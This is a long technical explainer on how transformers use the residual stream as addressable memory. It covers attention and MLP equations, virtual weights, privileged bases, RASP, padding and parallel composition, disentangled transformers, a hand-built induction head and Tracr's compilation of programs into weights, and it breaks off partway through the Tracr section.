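# The residual stream as addressable memory in compiled, hand-built and trained transformers

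## The residual stream, and what it means to call it memory

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and makes a prediction at each position. Almost all large language models are transformers. At each position the network keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back into it. Because every layer gets its input from the residual stream and puts its output there, many researchers also describe it as the network's memory.

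Training normally sets a network's weights, the numbers in its matrices. A person can also choose them by hand, or write a program and have a compiler produce them, so that the network carries out a known algorithm. Either method requires deciding where in the vector each intermediate result goes, as an assembly programmer decides which register holds which value. Whether trained networks organise themselves in a similar way is a separate and harder question, though the arithmetic is the same.

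### The equations

Suppose the input has n tokens, w₁ to wₙ. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, a column of d numbers, where d is the width. The version below is close to the one that Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual for writing weights by hand, use throughout. The network first looks up a vector for the token and a vector for its position, and adds them:

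$$x_i = E(w_i) + P(i)$$

Then come the layers, which alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between positions. Each position i computes a query, and each position j computes a key and a value, by multiplying its stream by three matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

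$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

Here d_k is the length of a query or key. The layer takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In models that generate text, the sum runs only over positions up to and including i, so position i receives no information from later tokens. Real layers contain several such units in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own four matrices, and the layer adds their outputs.

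The second type is the MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). It works on each position separately:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

The entry-by-entry maximum lets the layer compute functions that no single matrix could, such as the AND of two bits. Both updates add to the old vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns xᵢ into one score per possible output token.

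### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head has four matrices, but they only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions into the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \quad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic study of very small transformers, bases its analysis on splitting each attention head into a QK part and an OV part. The QK part determines how much weight position i gives to each position j. The OV part determines what the head copies from position j and in what form it arrives at position i.

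A head's two parts are separate in that the QK part contains all the nonlinearity. Once the attention weights α are fixed, the head only applies a matrix to other positions' streams. If we run an attention-only model, record all the weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step.

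Heads are also narrow. Elhage and colleagues mention 64 or 128 dimensions as common sizes for a head, while the stream can have tens of thousands. Each of a head's three input matrices therefore reads only a small subspace of the stream, and the head's output matrix writes the result to another.

### The memory reading

"Reading" from the stream, then, means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" means adding a vector to it. Because all writes are additions, the stream before any layer is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers wrote:

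$$x_i = x_i^{(0)} + o_i^{(1)} + o_i^{(2)} + \cdots$$

A later layer that reads with a matrix W_in receives the sum of W_in times each of these terms. If an earlier layer wrote its term through an output matrix W_out, the product W_in W_out describes how much of that term reaches the later layer, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. If the product is zero, the later layer reads nothing from the earlier layer's term.

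A slot is the subspace that a builder reserves for one variable, which is any quantity the program computes at every position, such as the previous token. The builder sets the producing layer's output matrix to write to the slot, sets each consuming layer's input matrix to read only the slot, and keeps every other layer from writing to it.

Nothing in the equations makes a layer's output fade, so a vector that layer 1 adds to the stream is still there at layer 50 unless a layer in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some trained layers do this. They liken the stream's dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth" because of this persistence, although they mainly call the stream a communication channel. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which presents a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, more plainly describes the stream as a type of memory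 that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones.

All of this follows from the additive updates rather than from experiments, so it holds for every transformer, including an untrained one with random weights. It shows that layers can keep their results in separate subspaces, but not whether training makes them do so.

Layer normalization complicates the memory picture. Practical transformers apply it before each read, subtracting the vector's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and then rescaling and shifting the entries by learned amounts. Subtracting the mean is linear and erases one fixed direction, and the learned rescaling and shift fold into the neighbouring weights. The division does not fold in, because its size depends on the whole vector. As Elhage and colleagues point out, it multiplies every entry by the same number, so it preserves directions. But a large value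 in one slot still shrinks what a layer reads from all the others, even when the slots are at right angles. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving layer normalization out of their compiled models.

### No preferred basis

One might expect a slot to be a block of coordinates, say numbers 40 to 59 of the vector. Builders usually do it that way because it is easy to read. Nothing in the architecture calls for it. Take any rotation R of the d-dimensional space, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by R's inverse. Each read then undoes the rotation in each write:

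$$(W_{\text{in}} R^{-1})(R\, W_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$$

The new network computes the same function as the old one, but every coordinate of its stream holds a different number. For this reason, the stream is usually said to have no privileged basis. A slot that occupied twenty coordinates may now spread across all of them, but it is still a twenty-dimensional subspace that the same layers read and write. The product above would also stay the same if the space were stretched or sheared, which does not preserve right angles. Two slots stay separate because the reader of one cancels whatever is written to the other, and putting them at right angles is a convenient way to arrange this.

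Trained models do favour particular coordinates to some extent. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates took extreme values at some point in the test text, whereas a model with no favoured coordinates would have spread such values evenly. The paper measured this with kurtosis, which reflects how often extreme values occur and equals 3 for a bell curve. The model's streams scored far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

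The experimenters then replaced a trained model's layer normalization with a variant that treats all directions alike, and rotated the whole model as described above. The loss hardly changed. They also trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as ordinary ones. So the network does not need its favoured coordinates, and something in training must produce them as a side effect. The experimenters tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight by that weight's own gradient history and so treats the coordinates separately.

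Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested the suspicion directly. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under gradient descent, although the gradient descent run needed roughly sixteen times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, which is a little strong for one small model and one dataset, but it agrees with what the larger study inferred by elimination. Neither experiment shows what the outlier coordinates encode. When looking for variables in a trained model, it is still safer to assume that a slot is a subspace in some unknown orientation, and that inspecting the coordinates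 in turn may well miss it.

### Two kinds of address

Memory needs addresses, and a transformer has two quite different kinds. A short program shows both:

```
k = 2
j = k
```

Each symbol is a token, and so is the line break, which makes seven tokens. At the last token, the network should compute the value of `k`, which is 2.

Suppose the builder sets aside three slots at every position: *token*, for the symbol itself; *name*, for the variable that the line assigns to; and *value*, which starts empty. A first head fills *name* by copying the token from two places back. So at the `2`, *token* holds 2 and *name* holds k, and at the final `k`, *token* holds k and *name* holds j. A second head then does the lookup. Its query and value both read the *token* slot, its key reads the *name* slot, and its output goes into the *value* slot.

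The query at the last position is "k", and only the position holding the `2` has a matching *name* slot. If the builder scales the weights so that a match scores 10 and everything else scores 0, the matching position gets a weight of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 6), about 0.9997, and the *value* slot at the last position receives almost exactly 2.

The slots are the first kind of address. The matrices fix them, as a machine instruction fixes which register it uses, so no input can make this head read its key from a different slot. The second kind is the position of the `2`, which is third in the sequence. The weights don't encode that position. The head finds it by matching content, so the same weights would still find it if ten unrelated assignments came between the two lines.

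The two kinds are nested, since the slots determine what counts as a match. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, a review that compares attention with older schemes for symbolic computation in vectors, puts it this way: keys serve as addresses and values as contents, and the three input matrices decide which components of the stream play which part. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, who trained a transformer on longer programs of just this type, likewise describe the stream as read/write memory that is addressable through learned linear projections. Even the first head fits the scheme, provided the position vector P(i) is in the stream. It matches on position numbers, which are content like any other, and Elhage and colleagues compare position vectors to token addresses for that reason. (Many recent models put position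 information into the queries and keys instead, and then the stream holds no such number.)

The residual stream differs from a computer's memory in at least two ways. A head can read from any position it can see but writes only to its own, and its lookup is soft. If the program assigned `k` twice, both positions would match equally well and the head would return the average of the two values, whereas Python would return the later one. Dhayalkar lists conditions under which attention approximates an exact lookup, including nearly orthogonal keys and attention weights concentrated on few positions. A builder can guarantee both conditions, but they may not hold in a trained model.

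### RASP, a language for such programs

Writing matrices by hand is slow, so much of the work in this area starts from a small programming language. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), whose operations correspond to the two types of layer. A RASP program starts with two sequences, `tokens` and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds further sequences of the same length.

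Element-wise operations compute each entry of a new sequence from the entries at the same position, as an MLP layer does. To use entries from other positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and returns a table of true and false values with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. `aggregate` takes that table and a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the selected columns. `select` corresponds to the QK part of the head and `aggregate` to the OV part.

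The following program marks every token that repeats the one before it:

```
prev   = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens)
repeat = (prev == tokens)
```

On the input "aab" the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are −1, 0, 1, so the table is

| | a (0) | a (1) | b (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 0 | F | F | F |
| position 1 | **T** | F | F |
| position 2 | F | **T** | F |

Position 0 selects nothing and gets a default value, here a dash. The result is `prev` = [–, a, a] and `repeat` = [F, T, F]. When a row selects several columns, their values are averaged. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a table whose rows select the first entry, the first two entries and all three entries of [10, 20, 30] yields [10, 15, 20].

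A RASP program also predicts how large a transformer the task needs, because each `aggregate` takes a head and must come in a later layer than its inputs. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. Removing a layer often reduced accuracy sharply, from 99.9% to 23.1% for reversing a sequence. It barely affected sorting, apparently because the trained network had found a shortcut that exploits the small alphabet. RASP predicts the number of layers and heads but not the width, since the language treats `prev` and `repeat` as names and doesn't specify where in the stream their values are stored. Tracr, Lindner and colleagues' compiler, has to determine the width and those locations.

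### Three ways to write down a value

The width of a slot depends on how the builder encodes the variable. A one-hot code uses k dimensions for a variable with k possible values, with a 1 in the dimension of the current value and 0 in the rest. A binary code numbers the values and uses one dimension for each bit of the number. A single-number code stores the quantity itself, or a fixed multiple of it, in one dimension. For a variable that ranges from 0 to 7, the value 5 is (0,0,0,0,0,1,0,0) in the first code, (1,0,1) in the second and plain 5 in the third.

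The wider codes are worth the extra space because attention can compare values only by dot product. Two one-hot codes have a dot product of 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise, which is the match that the lookup of `k` required. Binary codes also work if the bits are written as −1 and +1, since the dot product of two m-bit codes is m only when every bit agrees, though codes that differ in only a few bits score almost as high. Single numbers do not work directly, because 3 × 5 is larger than 3 × 3. Tracr accepts only one-hot inputs to its selectors.

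Averaging also affects the codes differently. The average of several one-hot codes gives the share of the selected positions that held each value. The average of single numbers is their mean, and Yang and colleagues note that constructions very often store a count C in this form, as C/n, where n is the input length, because uniform attention produces it. Averaging works worst for binary codes. The average of 1 and 2, written (0,0,1) and (0,1,0), is (0, ½, ½), and so is the average of 0 and 3, so no later layer could tell from that slot which pair the head had read.

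## How adding outputs can do the work of concatenating them

A transformer layer adds its result to the stream, although the simplest way to give every variable its own slot would be to append each result and leave the existing contents unchanged. A sum normally doesn't determine its parts, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 5 + 2, but vectors stay separate when added if their non-zero entries never fall in the same position.

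Let x be a vector of length a, and let f(x), the output of some layer, have length b. Pad both with zeros to length a + b and add them:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x \\ f(x) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ f(x) \end{bmatrix}$$

In every coordinate, one of the two terms is zero, so the sum equals the other term. For example, if x = (3, 4) and f(x) = (7), the sum is (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (3, 4, 7), which is the concatenation of x and f(x).

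The padding needs no extra computation. The layer's output matrix has rows of zeros for all components outside the slot it writes to, and a later layer's input matrix has columns of zeros for all components outside the slot it reads. Padding does require extra width, because a transformer's stream has the same length d at every layer. The b components that will hold f(x) must exist from the start, and they stay at zero until the layer runs.

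### Clean reads and virtual weights

Whether or not the slots are blocks of coordinates, the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues, the products W_in W_out, determine what a later layer receives from each earlier writer. To read the variable u_k that layer k wrote, and nothing else, the later layer needs a non-zero virtual weight for writer k and a virtual weight of zero for every other writer. If the weight for k is the identity matrix, the layer receives exactly u_k. (A one-hot variable allows slightly more. Its entries always sum to 1, so a row of equal virtual weights adds only a constant, which a bias can subtract.)

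Padded slots meet this condition trivially, but slots that aren't at right angles can meet it too. If one layer writes the number 3 along the direction (1, 0) and another writes 4 along (1, 1), the stream holds (3, 0) + (4, 4) = (7, 4). A reader with the row (1, −1) gets 7 − 4 = 3, and a reader with the row (0, 1) gets 4. Both reads are exact for any pair of numbers.

In a d-dimensional residual stream, variables whose dimensions add up to more than d cannot all have clean, complete linear reads, whatever directions the builder chooses. Suppose the output matrices are placed side by side to form one combined matrix, and the matching input matrices are stacked vertically to form another. If every read is clean and complete, the combined input matrix times the combined output matrix is the identity. The columns of the combined output matrix must then be linearly independent, and since each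 column has d entries, there can be at most d of them.

An attention head has three input matrices, so it has three virtual weights with each earlier component that writes to the residual stream. When that component is also a head, Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, according to whether the later head uses the earlier head's result in its query, key or value. Q- and K-composition affect which positions the later head attends to. In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier one has already moved, and the pair behaves like one additional head.

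Attention scores split up in a similar way, except that they involve pairs of slots. With m slots, the matrix W_QK becomes an m × m grid of blocks. Leaving out the division by √d_k,

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \big(u_i^{(a)}\big)^{\top} B_{ab}\; u_j^{(b)}$$

where the block B_ab compares slot a at position i with slot b at position j. If a builder sets every block but one to zero, the head compares exactly one slot with exactly one other.

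### Writing each component once

Padding works only if the destination holds zeros when the layer writes to it. Yang and colleagues say that hand-made constructions usually follow this rule when d doesn't need to be small, with each layer adding only to components that are still zero. The network then resembles a straight-line program, a list of assignments without loops or branches. Each component gets its value once, and every later layer can read it.

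Their transformer for balanced brackets follows the rule closely. A string of brackets is balanced if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point and the two totals are equal at the end. The embedding sets the first of the stream's four components to +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and the other three start at zero.

1. The first attention layer gives equal weight to all positions up to i. It averages the first component and writes the result, the running balance divided by i, to the second.
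2. The MLP layer takes the negative of the second component, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, and writes it to the third. This is an error signal, positive wherever closing brackets are ahead.
3. The second attention layer averages the error signal over all positions up to i and writes the result to the fourth.

On the input `())(` the stream ends up as follows:

| Position | Bracket | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
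|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | ) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | ) | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 4 | ( | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |

At the last position, component 2 is zero because the totals agree. Component 4 is 1/12 because the closing brackets were ahead earlier, so the string is not balanced. All four components are still readable at the end, including the two intermediate results that are no longer needed. MLP layers can cancel a stored value to free its component, but a write-once network never does this.

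### Moving a gadget to the right slots

Constructions in Yang and colleagues' manual are mostly small. One of them, an MLP layer that returns the larger of two numbers, takes a vector of length 2 and returns a single number. To use it in a stream of width 16, a builder must connect it to the right components. The routing lemma says that this is always possible. If f is an MLP layer and L and R are matrices, then the function that maps x to L f(Rx) is also an MLP layer, because the matrices fold into the weights:

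$$L\,f(Rx) = (L W_2)\max(0,\; (W_1 R)\,x + b_1) + L b_2$$

The same holds for an attention head. R multiplies its three input matrices from the right, and L multiplies its output matrix from the left. L can move inside the weighted average because the average is linear, and L does not affect the attention weights.

The maximum of two numbers p and q equals max(0, p) − max(0, −p) + max(0, q − p), since the first two terms make p and the third adds the difference if q is larger. As an MLP layer this is

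$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

with both biases zero. Suppose p is in component 3 of the stream, q is in component 7, and the result should go into component 12. Then R is a 2 × 16 matrix that picks out components 3 and 7, and L is a 16 × 1 matrix with a 1 in row 12. The folded W₁R is 3 × 16 and has non-zero entries only in columns 3 and 7. LW₂ is 16 × 3 and has non-zero entries only in row 12. The layer's output is therefore zero in 15 of its 16 components, and adding it to the stream leaves those 15 as they were.

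The padding identity is the case where L puts the output in an empty slot. The lemma lets a builder reorder, duplicate or drop components between layers. Yang and colleagues remark that constructions very often use it without saying so.

### Running two networks in one stream

Given two transformers of widths d₁ and d₂, a builder can make a single one of width d₁ + d₂ that runs both at once. Yang and colleagues call this parallel composition. If one network has fewer layers, the builder first adds layers that do nothing until the depths agree. The new embedding stacks the two old ones. Each layer of the first network then gets columns of zeros in its input matrices and rows of zeros in its output matrices:

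$$W_Q' = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O' = \begin{bmatrix} W_O \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_1' = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_2' = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

W_K and W_V change in the same way as W_Q, and the bias b₂ also gets zeros underneath. For the second network, the zeros go on the other side. A widened layer of the first network changes the stream from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + f₁(x₁), x₂), leaving unchanged the half that the second network's layers read.

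Yang and colleagues use a single attention head per layer, so they put the widened layers one after another, which doubles the depth. With several heads per layer, both attention steps fit in one layer, and the MLP layers merge into one with block-diagonal matrices.

The lemma requires transformers without layer normalization, because dividing by the standard deviation would let one network's values affect the other's. Suppose the first network's slots hold (3, −3). If the second network's slots hold (1, −1), the standard deviation of all four numbers is √5, and the first network reads about (1.34, −1.34). If the second network's slots hold (9, −9), the first network reads about (0.45, −0.45), although its own slots have not changed.

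Yang and colleagues partly solve this problem by storing every value together with its negative. The mean is then always zero, so normalization can only multiply the vector by some factor. An MLP layer without biases scales its output by the same factor. Attention is more sensitive because each position has its own factor, so two keys that should match equally well can get different scores.

### The disentangled transformer

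One can also change the architecture so that layers really do append. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, define such a model, the disentangled transformer, following an idea that Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced for their Transformer Programs. It has attention layers only. Let S be the number of token types and T the number of positions. The stream at position i starts as two one-hot codes side by side, one for the token and one for the position:

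$$y_i^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} e_{w_i} \\ e_i \end{bmatrix}, \qquad d_0 = S + T$$

Each head h has a single matrix A_h, which gives the scores, and no value matrix. It averages the complete streams of the positions it attends to, and the layer appends the averages:

$$y_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{bmatrix} y_i^{(\ell-1)} \\ \sum_j \alpha^{1}_{ij}\, y_j^{(\ell-1)} \\ \vdots \\ \sum_j \alpha^{H}_{ij}\, y_j^{(\ell-1)} \end{bmatrix}$$

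Here α^h is the softmax of the scores yᵢᵀA_h yⱼ, with later positions masked out. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the long vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

When each layer keeps the old stream, of length d, and each of its H heads appends another vector of length d, the new length is (1 + H)d. After L layers the stream has length (1 + H)ᴸ(S + T). Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, use a two-layer model with one head per layer. Its state starts at length 2D, with D components for content and D for position, and grows to 4D and then 8D. The two score matrices have sizes 2D × 2D and 4D × 4D and the output matrix 8D × D, so the model has 4D² + 16D² + 8D² = 28D² weights. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the stream would grow by a factor of 13¹², or about 23 trillion. Models that concatenate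 outputs are useful for small tasks and for proofs.

The vector grows so fast because heads copy everything, including what earlier heads copied. Each block of the final vector corresponds to one route by which information can reach position i. At every layer, the information either stays in place or moves through one of the heads. Two single-head layers therefore give four routes: through neither head, only the first, only the second, or both in turn. Muşat and colleagues find the same four routes in the equations of an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, where each route leads to its own subspace of the stream.

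The appended blocks make it fairly straightforward to set a network's weights by hand. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) construct a three-layer disentangled network for sequences in which each token depends on the one k steps back, where k varies between sequences and the network has to infer it. The first layer's matrix has two non-zero blocks. The token block contains the logarithms of the known transition probabilities, and the position block contains a large positive number for each permitted distance and a large negative number for every other distance. The two blocks' scores add, and the softmax exponentiates the sum, so the weight on an earlier token at a permitted distance is proportional to the probability that this token leads to the current one.

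Those weights are what the next layers need, but a head outputs only averages of streams. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, get them into the stream by letting each head append d_R further numbers that depend on how far back it looks. If these form a one-hot code for the distance, their average has the attention weight for distance g in its g-th component. The width recurrence becomes

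$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1} + H\,(d_{\ell-1} + d_R)$$

which reduces to the factor 1 + H when d_R is zero. In this variant the stream starts with the token code alone, so d₀ = S.

### Why it computes the same functions

Nichani and colleagues prove that attention-only transformers, which add each layer's output to the residual stream, can compute exactly the same functions as disentangled transformers, which append it. Any attention-only transformer, whatever its width, has an equivalent disentangled transformer with the same depth and number of heads. Conversely, an attention-only transformer of width d_L can reproduce any disentangled transformer whose stream has length d_L after its last layer.

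The converse also follows from the padding identity. The ordinary stream has length d_L from the start. The embedding puts the token code in the first S components, the position code in the next T, and zeros in the rest. At layer ℓ, only the first d_{ℓ−1} components are in use. The score matrix of head h is A_h padded with zeros, and its OV matrix copies the first d_{ℓ−1} components into the block reserved for that head, which starts right after component h·d_{ℓ−1}. That block was zero before, so adding the head's output to the stream has the same effect as appending it.

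For the other direction, take an ordinary transformer with stream xᵢ. The proof builds a matrix Z for each layer that converts the disentangled stream into the ordinary one:

$$Z^{(0)} = \begin{bmatrix} E & P \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Z^{(\ell)} = \begin{bmatrix} Z^{(\ell-1)} & W_{OV}^{1} Z^{(\ell-1)} & \cdots & W_{OV}^{H} Z^{(\ell-1)} \end{bmatrix}$$

The columns of E and P are the token and position vectors, and the OV matrices are those of layer ℓ. The claim is that xᵢ = Zyᵢ after every layer. It holds at the start, because multiplying [E P] by two one-hot codes picks one column from each and adds them. Now assume that it holds before layer ℓ, and write Z for Z⁽ℓ⁻¹⁾. Set the disentangled score matrix of each head to A_h = ZᵀW_QK Z, with the factor 1/√d_k folded in. The scores then agree,

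$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = y_i^{\top} Z^{\top} W_{QK}\, Z\, y_j = y_i^{\top} A_h\, y_j$$

and equal scores give equal attention weights. The ordinary layer's output is

$$x_i + \sum_h W_{OV}^{h} \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_j = Z y_i + \sum_h W_{OV}^{h} Z \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, y_j$$

The right-hand side is Z⁽ℓ⁾ times the longer disentangled vector, which completes the induction step. The disentangled output matrix is then the ordinary one multiplied by Z⁽ᴸ⁾.

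The matrix Z has only d rows, while its number of columns grows by a factor of 1 + H with each layer. Once it has more columns than rows, different disentangled streams can map to the same ordinary stream, and blocks that were separate in y may overlap in x. The theorem therefore guarantees equal outputs but does not determine how an ordinary model arranges its stream. Muşat and colleagues describe their disentangled model as equivalent to one with a very wide stream in which all activations are almost orthogonal. That is a reasonable description of an ordinary stream with more dimensions than it needs, but the proof does not show that a narrow stream behaves that way.

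### An induction head in thirteen dimensions

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, it predicts B. It needs two attention layers because the second uses a slot that the first must fill. In the first layer, every position copies the token before it into that slot. In the second, the current position looks for a position whose *previous* token matches its own token, and copies the token at that position. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that no one-layer transformer whose size is independent of the input length can compute induction heads.

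This example uses an alphabet of three tokens, A, B and C, and the input `CABA`. B followed the earlier A, so the correct prediction after the final A is B. The stream is 13 dimensions wide and has four slots: *position* (4 dimensions), *current* (3), *previous* (3) and *output* (3). All codes are one-hot, with token codes in the order A, B, C. The embedding fills *position* and *current*, and the other two slots start at zero. In the matrices below, the four blocks follow the same order as the slots, and the factor 10 already includes the division by √d_k.

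The first head is

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 10M & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} I_4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I_3 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I_3 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

turns the code for position i into the code for position i − 1. The query at position 3 is therefore 10 times the code for position 2. It scores 10 with the key at position 2 and 0 with the others. The value is the *current* slot, and the output goes into *previous*.

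The second head is

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 10 I_3 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & I_3 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & I_3 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ I_3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying the second head's input matrices by the first head's output matrix gives the virtual weights between the two. The product is I₃ for the key and zero for the query and value, so the second head reads the first head's result only through its key, an example of K-composition.

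After both layers, rounded to three decimals or better, the slots hold:

| Position | Token | *current* | *previous* | *output* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 2 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½) |
| 3 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

At position 4 the query is 10 times the code for A. Only position 3 has A in its *previous* slot, so its attention weight is about e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3), or 0.9999, and the head copies B, the token at position 3. The final matrix [0 0 0 I₃] reads the *output* slot, and B has the highest score.

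The other rows show what happens when the lookup fails. The tokens at positions 2 and 3 have not appeared before, so no key matches, all scores are about 0 and the head returns the average of every token it can see. Position 1 causes a further problem because it can attend only to itself. The first head copies position 1's own token into *previous*, as if C had followed C, and a second C later in the string would match this false entry. The usual fix is to start every input with a special beginning-of-sequence token. That token gets the false entry instead, and no later token matches it.

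When a string has several matches, the builder must decide what the head should return. In Yang and colleagues' example, `ACABDACDCA`, the last token is A and the three earlier A's were followed by C, B and C. With a beginning-of-sequence token in front, the head above would return the average of the three, ⅔ C and ⅓ B. Nichani and colleagues want this average, because their task is to estimate how likely each token is to come next. Yang and colleagues also want a version that returns the most recent match. They add a small term to the scores that grows with the position j, such as −1/j, scaled so that it can never lift a non-match above a match. The *position* slot already contains what this term requires, so adding it takes one more row in the query and key matrices but no new slot. With softmax attention, the builder must also scale up all the scores until the small difference between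 the terms for the last two matches is enough to decide the result. For `ACABDACDCA`, those terms are −1/5 and −1/8, counting the beginning-of-sequence token as position 1.

A disentangled transformer for `CABA` would have a final width of 4 × (3 + 4) = 28. The extra 15 dimensions hold copies that the algorithm never uses: the position codes that each head copies (4 + 4), and the second head's copy of everything the first head appended (7). An ordinary head avoids these extra dimensions because its value matrix selects what to copy.

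Nichani and colleagues build the same algorithm in disentangled form and test whether training finds it. They trained two-layer, single-head disentangled models on random sequences in which each token depends on one earlier position, its parent. If the parent is always the previous token, the solution is an induction head. The architecture keeps the slots separate, so training only has to learn which ones to connect. Almost all weights stayed small except in three blocks: the position-by-position block of the first layer, the block of the second layer that compares *current* with the copied token, and the block of the output matrix that reads the second head's result. Across 20 randomly drawn dependency patterns, the first layer put an average weight of 0.837 on the correct parent.

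Muşat and colleagues found much the same thing on a task with item-label pairs. They prove that if the weights start at zero and the data look the same after any rotation, the 28D² weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates became large, one for each step of the induction head.

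## How compilers such as Tracr give each variable its own subspace

For the thirteen-dimensional induction head, a person chose the slots and wrote the matrices to match. Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues, does both automatically for a RASP program. Their main example, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
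prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

In the models below, every position can attend to every other, so the program has to exclude later tokens itself. The selector `prevs` selects, for each position, only that position and earlier ones.

### From a program to sets of values

In the first of its six steps, Tracr traces the program into a directed graph, in which `tokens` and `indices` are the sources, the output variable is the sink, and each operation is a node. For `frac_prevs`, the graph runs from `tokens` to `is_x`, and from `is_x` and `indices` to `frac_prevs`. The selector gets no subspace of the residual stream because its table of true and false values exists only as an attention pattern while the head runs.

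In the second step, Tracr goes through the graph and lists the values each variable can take. The lists are finite because RASP operations are deterministic and the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length. `is_x` can be 0 or 1, and if the input has at most five tokens, `frac_prevs` can be any of eleven fractions from 0 to 1.

The compiler can't build the weights without these lists. A one-hot slot needs a dimension for each value, a lookup table needs an entry for each possible input, and an attention head's weights must encode which pairs of values match. A compiled model therefore works only for the vocabulary and length it was compiled for.

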